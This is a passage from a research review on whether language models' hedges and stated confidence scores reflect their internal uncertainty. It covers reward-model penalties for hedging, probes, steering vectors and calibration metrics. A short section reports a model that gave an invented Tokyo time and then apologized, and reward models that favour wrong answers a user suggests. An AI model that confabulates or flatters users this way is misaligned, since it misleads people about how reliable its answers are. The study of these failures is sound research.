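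Leng and colleagues found a similar bias in requested scores. They compared two models with their preference-trained versions, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, and asked each for a confidence score from 0 to 10 after its answer. The preference-trained versions' scores clustered near the top of the scale. The researchers then took responses that raters had chosen or rejected and added random confidence scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of a response differed only in this number, reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even if raters had rejected the response. Preference datasets rarely contain such scores, so the reward models probably generalized from other signs of certainty or doubt. The result is compatible with the low rewards for boosters, because this experiment compared high scores with low ones, not with responses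 that had no score.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. PPO-M trains the reward model further on the same kind of material, so that a chosen response earns more with a high score and a rejected response earns more with a low one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training:

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5),

where r̂ is the reward for the response with its confidence score removed, Δ is a running average of recent rewards, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2. With a stated confidence of 0.9, a response one point above the average gains 0.8 and a response one point below it loses 0.8. On six question sets and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, both methods generally gave a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than ordinary PPO. On mathematics problems, PPO-M cut the ECE of Llama3-8B by 6.44 percentage points while its accuracy rose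 by 2.73.

Changing how the reward treated requested confidence scores changed the scores, which is causal evidence for the view that they are a learned style. But the corrected models may not be reporting an internal signal. Unlike some later training methods, neither method compares the score with such a signal. Both reward high confidence in responses that the reward model rates highly, and a policy could predict those ratings partly from the topic or the type of question.

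### Reward models in 2026

Newer reward models penalize hedges at least as heavily. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used, along with four recent ones, including the leader of a standard ranking called RewardBench 2. They took questions from four sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and wrote right and wrong answers in two forms: "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." A good reward model, they argue, should satisfy

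r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I),

where C is a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U the added expression of uncertainty. So a hedge should cost a correct answer a little and help an incorrect one.

The actual rewards did not follow this order. With the hedge added, the reward models scored the correct answer above an incorrect one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly.

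To test whether the penalty for hedging depended on real uncertainty, the researchers split the questions by whether a reward model ranked the unhedged answers correctly. For each group, they measured how often the model scored the unhedged version of the correct answer above the hedged version. The table gives these rates for grade-school mathematics and PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers.

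| Reward model | Accuracy drop (points) | Plain version wins, mathematics: ranking right / wrong | Plain version wins, PlausibleQA: ranking right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 78.6% / 61.4% | 71.1% / 55.0% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | 100.0% / 99.4% | 97.5% / 82.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 100.0% / 99.7% | 95.0% / 78.9% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 | 99.9% / 99.6% | 84.6% / 23.5% |
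| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 100.0% / 100.0% | 98.8% / 87.2% |

In mathematics, the newer models almost always favoured the plain version, whether or not they could rank the answers. On PlausibleQA, this preference weakened where their ranking was wrong, and in the AllenAI model it reversed. The oldest model had the smallest penalty, partly because its accuracy was often near chance and could not fall much further.

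The uncertainty in this test is the reward model's. During training, the policy's uncertainty is what matters, and the reward model receives only the policy's text. Even a reward model that did not penalize hedges on questions that were hard for it would encourage faithful hedging only if the same questions were hard for the policy.

Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty with a simple change to each reward model's activations. They took the difference between the model's average activations on hedged and plain answers as a direction, then subtracted the part of each activation that lay along it. The average penalty shrank to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The models then generally scored plain wording higher when their ranking was right and hedged wording higher when it was wrong, and their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Much of the penalty therefore acts like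 a fixed deduction that masks this more sensible pattern.

The same intervention also affected the ranking of ordinary chatbot responses, many of them much longer than the test sentences. In 257 RewardBench 2 comparisons where it changed the winner, another language model rated the new winners' uncertainty at 3.29 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.40 for the old winners. Fein and colleagues did not measure how much of the bias a chatbot picks up from such a reward model.

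### What a constant penalty does

A fixed deduction has a predictable effect on a policy. Training of this kind aims to maximize

E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, KL is a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the cost of moving. The best possible policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

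where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose each response has a plain and a hedged version, and the hedged version always earns c less. Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z(x) and the rest of the reward:

π(hedged) / π(plain) = [π₀(hedged) / π₀(plain)] × exp(−c/β).

The penalty thus multiplies the odds of hedging by the same factor for every claim, whatever the model's internal state.

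Suppose that before preference training a model hedges 60% of the claims it is unsure of and 20% of those it is sure of, which are odds of 1.5 and 0.25. A penalty of c/β = 2 multiplies both odds by about 0.135, reducing them to 0.203 and 0.034. The model then hedges about 17% of the claims it is unsure of and 3% of those it is sure of.

After a uniform penalty, hedging is rare but still depends on the model's internal state. If the model is unsure of half its claims, the share of hedges that fall on those claims rises from 75% to 84%, while the share of plain sentences that state them rises from 33% to 46%. A uniform penalty can thus make a model sound overconfident even though its remaining hedges still indicate uncertainty. The accuracy figures from Zhou and colleagues are consistent with this, since the hedged answers were wrong more often, although the models could also have been responding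 to signs that a question was difficult.

A large enough penalty makes the distinction useless in practice. With a penalty of 6, the model hedges about 0.4% of unsure claims and 0.06% of sure ones. Even if the model were unsure of every claim in a set of thirty-claim biographies, only about one biography in nine would contain a hedge.

The calculation assumes that training reaches the best policy and that the starting model's hedging already depended on its internal state. If that model had merely learned to hedge about obscure botanists, regardless of its internal state, the penalty would make those hedges rarer but no more informative. Evidence of a uniform penalty therefore can't settle whether hedges track uncertainty, because that depends on what the model learned in earlier training.

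Long outputs add a further uncertainty, because a reward model gives a whole response one score. If each hedge lowers that score by the same amount, the calculation applies to each claim separately. If the reward model instead lowers the score once for an uncertain tone, fewer biographies will contain hedges, but those that do will contain as many as before. The experiments on reward models used single answers or a single appended score, so they can't show which of these happens.

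### Rewards that depend on topic or tone

Hedges lose more of their meaning when the reward for them varies with something unrelated to the model's uncertainty. Suppose raters penalize hedges in history by 2 but reward them in medicine by 3. The model above would then hedge 97% of the medical claims it was unsure of and 83% of those it was sure of. It would hedge a medical claim it was sure of far more often than a historical claim it was unsure of, so a difference in hedging between the two would mostly reflect the topic. Within medicine, the odds of hedging would still be six times higher for unsure claims, but this would help readers little because almost everything would be hedged. A reward for tone could have a similar effect. If raters liked one modest remark near the end of every biography, a claim's position could come to affect hedging more than the model's doubt about it.

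Some evidence suggests that real rewards vary in this way. In the experiment by Fein and colleagues, the AllenAI reward model scored a wrong answer higher with a hedge in 62.6% of PlausibleQA questions but only 5.6% of mathematics questions. The gap probably doesn't reflect only how often the reward model was wrong, because the table shows a similar contrast for correct answers even among questions whose answers it had ranked wrongly. Training on such rewards would encourage a policy to hedge more on some types of question than on others.

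### Performed hesitancy in essays

Models can also hedge too much. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) describes one form of this, "performed hesitancy", as wording that sounds uncertain but isn't tied to evidence or to a particular degree of doubt. A typical example is a remark that a question is complex. Bakhshi contrasts such remarks with genuine markers, such as "may", "probably" or a mention of the evidence for a claim.

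The study compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four language models, on topics from philosophy to technology policy. The human essays dated from before ChatGPT. The models had a target of 1,500 words, which makes these the longest outputs in the evidence on learned style. The models' essays contained 0.114 markers of performed hesitancy per sentence, about twice the rate for experts (0.057) and non-experts (0.058). The models used genuine markers at a rate of 0.242 per sentence, between the non-experts' 0.182 and the experts' 0.283. They also left the question open at the end in 24% of essays, compared with 2.7% for experts.

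Bakhshi found no significant differences between the four models on the study's combined measures and concludes that the pattern belongs to language models in general. With only 12 to 31 essays from each model, the study could easily have missed real differences. The prompt is a bigger problem because it included instructions to acknowledge a counterargument and to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which the human writers did not have. Bakhshi suspects that these instructions reduced performed hesitancy, but they could just as well have produced much of it. A language model also did the annotation, without a full check against human annotators.

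Bakhshi classified the remarks by their wording and measured no internal signal, so even a perfect count could not show that they were empty. A model might still write "this is a complex question" mainly when its repeated answers disagree. The study also did not compare models before and after preference training. Its figures show that a bias against hedged answers can coexist with frequent expressions of doubt. A reward that depends on genre could produce both by favouring unhedged statements of fact and a modest tone in essays.

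### The polite liar

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) bases a philosophical version of the preference-data argument on Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. Frankfurt distinguishes a liar, who must keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from a bullshitter, who is indifferent to the truth and cares only about the impression made. DeVilling argues that preference training builds this indifference into a model without any intention to deceive. Raters reward fluent, complete answers and penalize admissions of ignorance, so training selects for sounding reliable, and on this account hedging is another way to make a good impression.

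DeVilling describes a model that gave the exact time in Tokyo without access to a clock, then apologized when the user questioned it. The apology could mean that the model had information about its own limits and left it out of the first answer, or it could equally be another response that served to please the user. Fein and colleagues found that reward models often favour agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions where they could otherwise rank the answers correctly.

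DeVilling also separates calibration from humility. A model whose internal confidence is perfectly calibrated can still state every answer without hedging, so its wording doesn't reflect that confidence and readers get no warning about its errors.

DeVilling's argument is weakest in its premise that truth has no influence on the reward. The best reward model that Fein and colleagues tested scored correct mathematics solutions above incorrect ones about 85% of the time, so truth does affect the reward, though a hedge can outweigh it. Even a reward that ignored truth would not make hedges meaningless if it deducted the same amount for each one. The argument therefore explains flat, unsupported assertions better than it shows that the hedges a model still writes mean nothing.

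### How often current models guess

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess, which suggests that preference training does not always lead to confident guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures what it calls a hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. The rate covers only the questions a model does not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it guesses instead of declining. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

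Lowering the hallucination rate may also reduce the number of correct answers. On an earlier version of the test, described in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51%, which means about 19 wrong answers and 18 refusals per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Argon answered 50% correctly and had a rate of 15%, which means 7 or 8 wrong answers per 100 questions, with the rest declined. Their overall scores were almost equal, at 43 and 42. The rates also depend on the version of the test. After an update, Argon's fell from 15% to 4%, while Astra's barely changed.

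These figures can't identify the cause of the differences. Two models could have equally good internal signals but decline to answer at different levels of confidence, as GPT-4o did when researchers told it to use different thresholds. A model with a poor signal could also reach a low rate by declining whole categories of obscure questions. The figures come without details of each model's preference data or rewards, and the models differ in knowledge and in how much they reason before answering. Declining a question also differs from hedging one claim in a long answer.

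Making each model answer the questions it had declined would narrow the possible explanations for its refusals. If a model did as well on those questions as on the ones it had chosen to answer, its refusals would look like a habit. If it did much worse, they would depend on something related to its knowledge, though that could still be a cue in the question, such as an obscure name.

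## The view that the signal exists but is distorted when put into words

On the third view, a model has useful information about its own reliability, but its stated confidence reflects little of it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* calls this a "readout failure". A typical sign is that chatbots with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

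The distortion view claims both that a model has an informative internal signal of its uncertainty and that its wording depends on that signal, though it reflects it poorly. A good probe supports only the first claim, because a model whose wording is purely learned style could also have such a signal.

Readers could correct for some kinds of distortion but not others. In the Velling example, sampling consistency was 0.95 for "botanist", 0.5 for the birth year and 0.9 for Copenhagen. A model that overstated all three by a similar amount would still give the birth year the lowest score, and a reader could learn to adjust for the excess. A model that reported 95% for everything above 0.4 would give all three the same score, and no later correction could recover the difference. If the scores instead followed something like the person's fame, they would hardly count as a report of the internal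 signal, even a distorted one.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miranda Muqing Miao and Lyle Ungar make the most direct case for a readout failure in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They tested three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three kinds of prompt. The correctness prompt asked for an answer without mentioning confidence. The confidence prompt asked the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how sure it was that it could solve a problem, but not to solve it. The joint prompt asked for the rating first and then the solution. They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model wrote anything.

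They also sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share of correct ones as the model's accuracy on that question. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has no post-training, a linear probe on activations from the correctness prompt predicted accuracy with an R² of up to 0.55, explaining up to 55% of the variation. A second probe, on activations from the confidence prompt, predicted stated confidence with an R² of up to 0.85.

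The researchers then compared the weights of the two probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the weights point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately, and that it fails to use its representation of accuracy when it states its confidence.

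Miao and Ungar also compared the confidence and accuracy directions under the confidence and joint prompts, this time computing each direction as the difference between average activations for high and low values. The similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 with the confidence prompt but fell as low as −0.63 with the joint prompt. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model treats signs of effort as signs of competence, and so is most confident on the problems it finds hardest.

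The experiment does not support that name well. The joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, so the model had read an instruction to solve the problem but had not yet written any reasoning. The last token also has a different role in each prompt, because the confidence prompt ends just before the score and the joint prompt ends with a template for the answer. The two extreme values come from different layers, 21 and 15, so the change within any one layer is probably smaller. The reversal may be real, but it is not evidence about what happens to confidence during a long reasoning trace.

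### What perpendicular probes can show

Probe weights at right angles do not imply that the probes' readings are unrelated. Imagine a model whose activations contain only two features: how obscure a person is, and how many rival birth dates the model has for that person. One probe has weights (1, 0) and reads only obscurity. The other has weights (0, 1) and reads only the rival dates. The weights are perpendicular. But if the two features correlate at 0.8, because obscure people tend to have more rival dates, the readings correlate at 0.8 as well. In general, the correlation between two readings is

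r = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where a and b are the lists of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Cosine similarity leaves Σ out.

The result also depends on how the researcher computes a direction. A difference between average activations tends to point along Σa rather than a, since people with a high reading on one feature usually differ on the other too. In the example, the two differences point along (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), so their cosine similarity is about 0.98, whereas probe weights for the same two readings give 0. Miao and Ungar used probe weights for the figure of 0.04 and differences of averages for +0.26 and −0.63, so the first figure can't be compared with the other two.

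A single pair of directions might miss a relationship, so Miao and Ungar extracted ten directions that helped to predict each quantity. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as for random sets. Angles don't directly measure whether the readings are correlated, but two of their other tests used the readings themselves. In one, they looked for the combinations of readings from each set that correlated most strongly on held-out questions, and the highest correlation in any layer was 0.40. In the other, they predicted each quantity from the other's directions, which explained at most 5.6% of the variance. These results rule out a hidden correlation anywhere near 0.8.

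These findings also weaken the case for distortion. If stated confidence hardly varies with what the accuracy probe measures, it is hard to call it a distorted version of that signal. A learned style unrelated to the signal would produce the same pattern. The weak relationship might also follow from the labels alone. If a model's confidence scores have little to do with its accuracy, probes trained to predict the two will give largely unrelated readings. In that case, the geometry describes the mismatch between confidence and accuracy without explaining it.

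It is also unclear how much of the accuracy signal reflects the model rather than the question, because a probe applied before the model has written an answer may mostly detect how hard the question looks. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, a classifier given only the words of the question matched or outperformed a probe in 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, at the earliest layer where the probe worked. Those probes predicted consistency rather than accuracy, but the same concern applies to accuracy probes.

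Activations do not always contain much more information than the output does. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, probes separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for measures based on output probabilities. But on three sets of more ordinary questions, the probability that Qwen2-7B assigned to an answer being true reached 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as the internal measure. On hard multiple-choice questions, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's activations just before its answer separated right choices from wrong ones slightly less well (0.59) than its token probabilities did (0.62). So models sometimes hold information that their output lacks, but mostly where they have learned a common falsehood. On ordinary questions, much of the available information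 already reaches the token probabilities, and any further loss must occur when the model turns it into a score or a phrase.

### Steering the score towards the probe's estimate

Miao and Ungar next tested whether they could change stated confidence directly. They collected ratings for the same questions under 11 versions of the confidence prompt, ten of which added a note about how confident to be. In one note, they told the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities and should usually stay below 20. In another, they told it to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for ratings below 25 from those for ratings above 75, then averaged these differences across questions to get their steering vector.

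Adding or subtracting the vector moved the ratings smoothly. Mistral-7B's average rating on mathematics problems was 65 without steering, 23 under the strongest negative steering and 99 under the strongest positive steering. Vectors built from mathematics problems also worked on trivia and general knowledge, and vectors from base models worked on their chatbot versions.

Both sides of each comparison come from the same question, so the vector can't simply reflect difficulty or topic. It probably reflects the notes, because the instructions about how confident to sound changed a great deal between versions of the prompt, while the model's chance of solving the problem changed little, if at all. The vector may capture a tone that the model adopts on request. It clearly controls the score, but this doesn't show that it carries a self-evaluation when no one has told the model how to sound.

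To improve calibration, the researchers first used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of solving each problem. They then applied the vector at the strength that had produced that level of confidence on other problems, and averaged 50 ratings. On mathematics problems, this cut the ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral-7B, and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen2.5-7B. Scores for individual problems also improved, with the average gap between a problem's score and the model's accuracy on it falling from between 20 and 40 points to between 9 and 12.

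In this procedure, however, the researchers use the probe's estimate to set the score, so a program that printed the estimate would achieve the same result. The improvement shows that the estimate is good and that the vector can be used to raise or lower the score, but not that the model has its own blocked pathway from the information the probe reads to the score.

These results are compatible with the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that Gemma stores an evaluation next to its answer. Miao and Ungar recorded activations before the model answered, so their scores were forecasts of success. A model could forecast badly and still evaluate its answer afterwards. The findings would conflict only if the stored evaluation were supposed to be a good estimate of correctness, and Kumaran has since argued that it mostly reflects a readiness to commit.

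### Components that raise confidence in the model's own answer

The components that Zhao and colleagues linked to inflated scores may be a source of the distortion. To find them, the researchers had two models answer factual questions and then rate each answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one, left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and measured how much the model's preference for high scores over low ones changed.

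The true answer raised this preference in some cases and sharply lowered it in others. The researchers used only the cases where it fell, to isolate the model's extra confidence in its own wrong answer. They estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to that extra confidence. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 3,000 most important connections, out of about 528,000, reproduced more than 70% of the effect, and removing them eliminated about three quarters of the preference for high scores. Eight of the ten most important components on one question set were also in the top ten on the other two.

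A control experiment tested what these components respond to. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen had answered "architect". The researchers replaced this in turn with the correct answer, "politician", a plausible wrong answer, "priest", and an unrelated phrase, "board game". Across many such questions, the correct answer lowered the preference for high scores by 8.5 units on average, the plausible wrong answer by 7.7 and the unrelated phrase by 8.7. The components therefore raise confidence in whatever the model itself answered, whether or not it is right.

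This is good evidence of a process that inflates scores regardless of correctness. For the distortion view to hold, the model must also have a more accurate internal signal. That signal might be present in the cases where the true answer raised confidence. The top ten components in those cases were entirely different, but the researchers did not intervene on them.

### Low calibration error from nearly constant scores

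If inflation hides a good signal, weakening the inflation should reveal it. Zhao and colleagues tried two interventions on the ten most important components, replacing their outputs with fixed averages and steering them away from high confidence. Replacing the outputs cut the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, from 0.570 to 0.018.

A model can also reach an ECE of 0.018 by giving every answer nearly the same low score. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence p and the outcome Y, helps to tell the two apart. It splits into three parts:

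Brier = E[(p − Y)²] = reliability − resolution + a(1 − a).

Here a is the model's accuracy, reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, and resolution measures how much accuracy differs between those levels. A model that always states its average accuracy has a reliability and resolution of 0, so its Brier score is a(1 − a). To do better, it must state higher confidence, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones.

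*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* applies this split to 842 questions. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among sampled answers (0.033 against 0.068) but only half the resolution, because the stated scores stayed close to the models' average accuracy.

The same check works for Qwen2.5-3B in the study by Zhao and colleagues. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy equals its average stated confidence minus its original ECE. The table compares its best Brier score under steering with the Brier score from assigning every answer the same confidence.

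| Question set | Accuracy | Original Brier score | Best steered Brier score | Constant score, a(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 17.0% | 0.430 | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| NQOpen | 20.8% | 0.485 | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| MMLU | 62.5% | 0.310 | 0.263 | 0.234 |

Steering greatly improved the scores. On the first two sets, however, they were only slightly better than a constant confidence rating would get, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they were worse. Stronger steering removed even the small advantage. On PopQA, at a strength of 0.8, the ECE and the Brier score were both 0.170, exactly what a model with 17% accuracy would get by rating every answer 0.

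Llama's results on PopQA follow a similar pattern. At the ECE of 0.018, its Brier score was 0.161, about what it would get by giving every answer the same confidence if it answered about 20% of the questions correctly. Three strong steering settings gave Brier scores between 0.161 and 0.163. A gentler setting had a higher ECE, 0.063, but a lower Brier score, 0.146, so it must have preserved some difference in confidence between right and wrong answers that the better-calibrated settings lost.

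Most of the fall in ECE thus came from lowering the scores. Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits one curve to the finished scores without changing the model, reached an ECE of 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to beat such methods, and they suggest that strong interventions may also damage useful processing. A good signal could still exist elsewhere in the model, but removing the inflation did not add much of it to the scores.

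### Scores bunched near the top

The studies so far cover only a few models. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with an internal signal in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model answered questions from eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The internal signal was the probability the model gave to its chosen option.

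Across individual answers, the average correlation between probabilities and confidence scores was only 0.135. The correlation was higher, at 0.48, for averages over whole tasks, where models and prompts with higher probabilities also tended to have higher scores. But a user deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs scores that differ from one answer to the next.

The correlation of 0.135 is weak partly because many models give almost every answer a score near the top, which can make a real dependence on internal confidence look weak. Suppose a model's internal confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model states 9 when that confidence is in the lowest 5% and 10 otherwise. The stated score depends entirely on internal confidence, yet the two correlate at only 0.38. If the model switched from 9 to 10 at the midpoint, the correlation would be 0.87. But the bunching would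 have to be extreme to account for a correlation of 0.135 by itself. In this example, even a model that stated 10 for 99% of its answers would reach 0.17.

In an analysis of all the settings, Zhang and colleagues found that a wider spread of stated scores went with a higher correlation between the scores and the internal probabilities, but also with larger gaps between them. They call stated confidence a "lossy channel" that preserves some of the ordering of answers but not the exact values. Updated models changed in both directions. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the spread of scores in the 14-billion-parameter base models fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points, and the correlation across the models compared fell from 0.34 to 0.22.

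The chatbot versions had a worse expected calibration error (ECE) than their base models, 0.287 against 0.191, but a slightly higher correlation, 0.172 against 0.118, though the difference in correlation was not quite statistically significant. Post-training therefore made the scores too high without clearly weakening their link to the internal signal, as the distortion view predicts. The chatbots' option probabilities were also often close to 1, which left less variation for the scores to follow.

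On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with freely worded answers, the researchers used semantic entropy instead. Lower entropy went with higher stated confidence, and the correlation averaged about 0.40 for the chatbots and 0.19 for the base models across ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models. On CoQA, where models answer questions about a passage, both averages were below 0.1. The prompts may have put the base models at a disadvantage because they contained example answers with random confidence scores, which a base model is especially likely to imitate.

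Irrelevant text also affected the scores. Zhang and colleagues put short remarks before the questions, some praising the model, some criticizing it and some about unrelated matters. All three kinds raised the average score. Praise raised it from 8.43 to 8.81 and cut the correlation with option probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Unrelated remarks cut the correlation to 0.18. Instructing the model to make its score reflect its output probabilities had no significant effect. These results suggest that the scores depend partly on the tone of the conversation, and that asking for a faithful report doesn't remove that dependence.

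The scores still contained some useful information. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and chose between them by vote. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal votes and 78.3% with votes weighted by the model's stated scores.

### Steering hedges in one-sentence answers

Models may produce requested confidence scores and hedges through different mechanisms, so the closest evidence for long answers comes from an experiment on wording. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer trivia questions in at most one sentence and to hedge where they were uncertain. A second language model rated how much doubt each answer expressed, defined as 1 minus its decisiveness. The experiment measured internal uncertainty by semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers.

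In Llama-3.1-8B, expressed doubt correlated with semantic entropy at 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. The PopQA figure overstates the distortion because a model that declines to answer in all ten samples gives responses with the same meaning, so its semantic entropy is 0 even though it expresses the greatest possible doubt. Llama-3.1-8B did this on 31% of PopQA questions but only 1.4% of TriviaQA questions. Its average correlation over the three sets was 0.34, compared with 0.60 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. The link in the larger model is much closer than in the studies of requested scores. The mismatch may therefore shrink with scale, although one larger model isn't enough to establish a trend.

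Ji and colleagues then computed a vector by subtracting the average activations on questions that led to confident answers from those on questions that led to doubtful ones. They recorded the activations at the last token of the question, so the vector reflects something present before the answer begins. A model would need information of this kind to hedge before stating a claim, though the vector could also reflect a cue in the question. Adding the vector made answers more doubtful and subtracting it made them more confident in all three of the smaller models tested. A vector from one question set also worked on the others.

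The vector may have as much to do with refusing as with hedging. For the calibration experiment, the researchers built it from answers with an expressed doubt of at least 0.9 and answers with at most 0.05. They told the judge to score a refusal as 1, but an answer that began by saying the model was not really sure as only 0.4, so the doubtful group must have consisted mostly of refusals. In one example, a model had correctly named the Harlem River as the third river around Manhattan. With moderate steering it gave the same answer but said it was not certain, and with strong steering it said it could not verify the name. Hedging and refusal seem to lie along the same direction, at different strengths.

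To match wording to uncertainty, the researchers set the steering strength for each question by how far semantic entropy exceeded expressed doubt. They steered only answers that a detector had flagged as likely to be wrong. The rate of confident wrong answers fell by about 30% on average across four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of questions, and the correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy rose from 0.34 to 0.55.

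Refusals account for most of that improvement. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, while its rate of correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. Of the 10.1-point fall in confident wrong answers, 6.7 points came from the model giving fewer wrong answers overall, and only 3.4 points came from it hedging more of them. Random vectors of similar strength also helped. On TriviaQA, a random vector reduced confident wrong answers from 23.3% to 20.1%, close to the real vector's 19.0%. The real vector had a clearer advantage on NQ-Open, where it reduced them from 40.2% to 26.2%, compared with 35.2% for a random one.

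As in the study by Miao and Ungar, the researchers connected the signal to the words themselves. In one version, they replaced the sampled measure of uncertainty with probes on the activations at the end of the question. This still reduced confident wrong answers on all three sets, though by only one point on TriviaQA. Llama's activations therefore contain some of the information needed to hedge better, and its wording can be adjusted to express it.

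Ji and colleagues limit their claims to sentence-length answers. Their method applies the vector at the same strength to every token, which makes sense when the answer contains a single claim. In a biography of Velling, it would make every sentence more hesitant, including the well-supported one about botany. Correcting the hedges in a long answer would require estimating the uncertainty of each claim and making a separate adjustment where each claim begins.

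## Whether probes, token entropy and sampling measure the same uncertainty

The three views compare a model's words with its internal uncertainty, but researchers measure that uncertainty in several ways, and the evidence can seem to favour a different view depending on the measure. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges the measures by where in the computation they are taken. A model's activations determine its token probabilities, which determine how its sampled answers spread over different meanings. Each step discards information, so late measures can miss doubt that was present earlier, while early measures can pick up things other than doubt about the claim.

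The survey uses a small Qwen model to illustrate both problems. On a math question, the model's sampled answers gave the same wrong result, although its activations lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. On an opinion question, its token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, but the sampled answers all expressed the same position.

For short answers, the measures overlap a lot. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B had answered TriviaQA questions correctly. A classifier that used only the meanings of sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.871. Adding information from token probabilities raised this to 0.884, and adding activations raised it to 0.908. The activations helped most with errors the model made confidently. In longer text, each measure is affected more by factors unrelated to whether a claim is true.

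### Token probabilities and freedom of wording

Token entropy reflects freedom of wording as well as doubt about facts. A model has many more choices about what to write in a biography than in a short answer, including which fact to give next.

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, tested token entropy on HalluEntity, a dataset of 157 ChatGPT biographies divided into 18,785 short units such as dates, places and phrases. About 15% of the units are wrong. Token entropy, computed from Llama 3 8B's probabilities, separated wrong units from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.57. At the threshold that best balanced missed errors against false alarms, it caught 86% of the wrong units, but only 17% of the units it flagged were wrong, compared with about 15% if units were flagged at random.

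Position in the sentence explains part of this. In the first six words of a sentence, 9% were wrong, compared with 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six. But token probabilities gave more false alarms near the start and missed more errors near the end. A sentence can open in many ways, but its early words narrow what can follow, so the model may complete it confidently with a false detail.

The best of the five scores, Focus, reached 0.78. It uses only keywords and carries uncertainty forward from earlier words, so it misses fewer errors at the end of a sentence. It still gave high uncertainty to many correct names, including the film title "A Bronx Tale".

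ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but 17 other models supplied the probabilities, so the scores measure how surprising the text was to other models, which may not match ChatGPT's own uncertainty. The study is good evidence that surprise is a poor guide to error in long text, but weaker evidence about how well a model's own token probabilities reflect its uncertainty.

### Claim-conditioned probability

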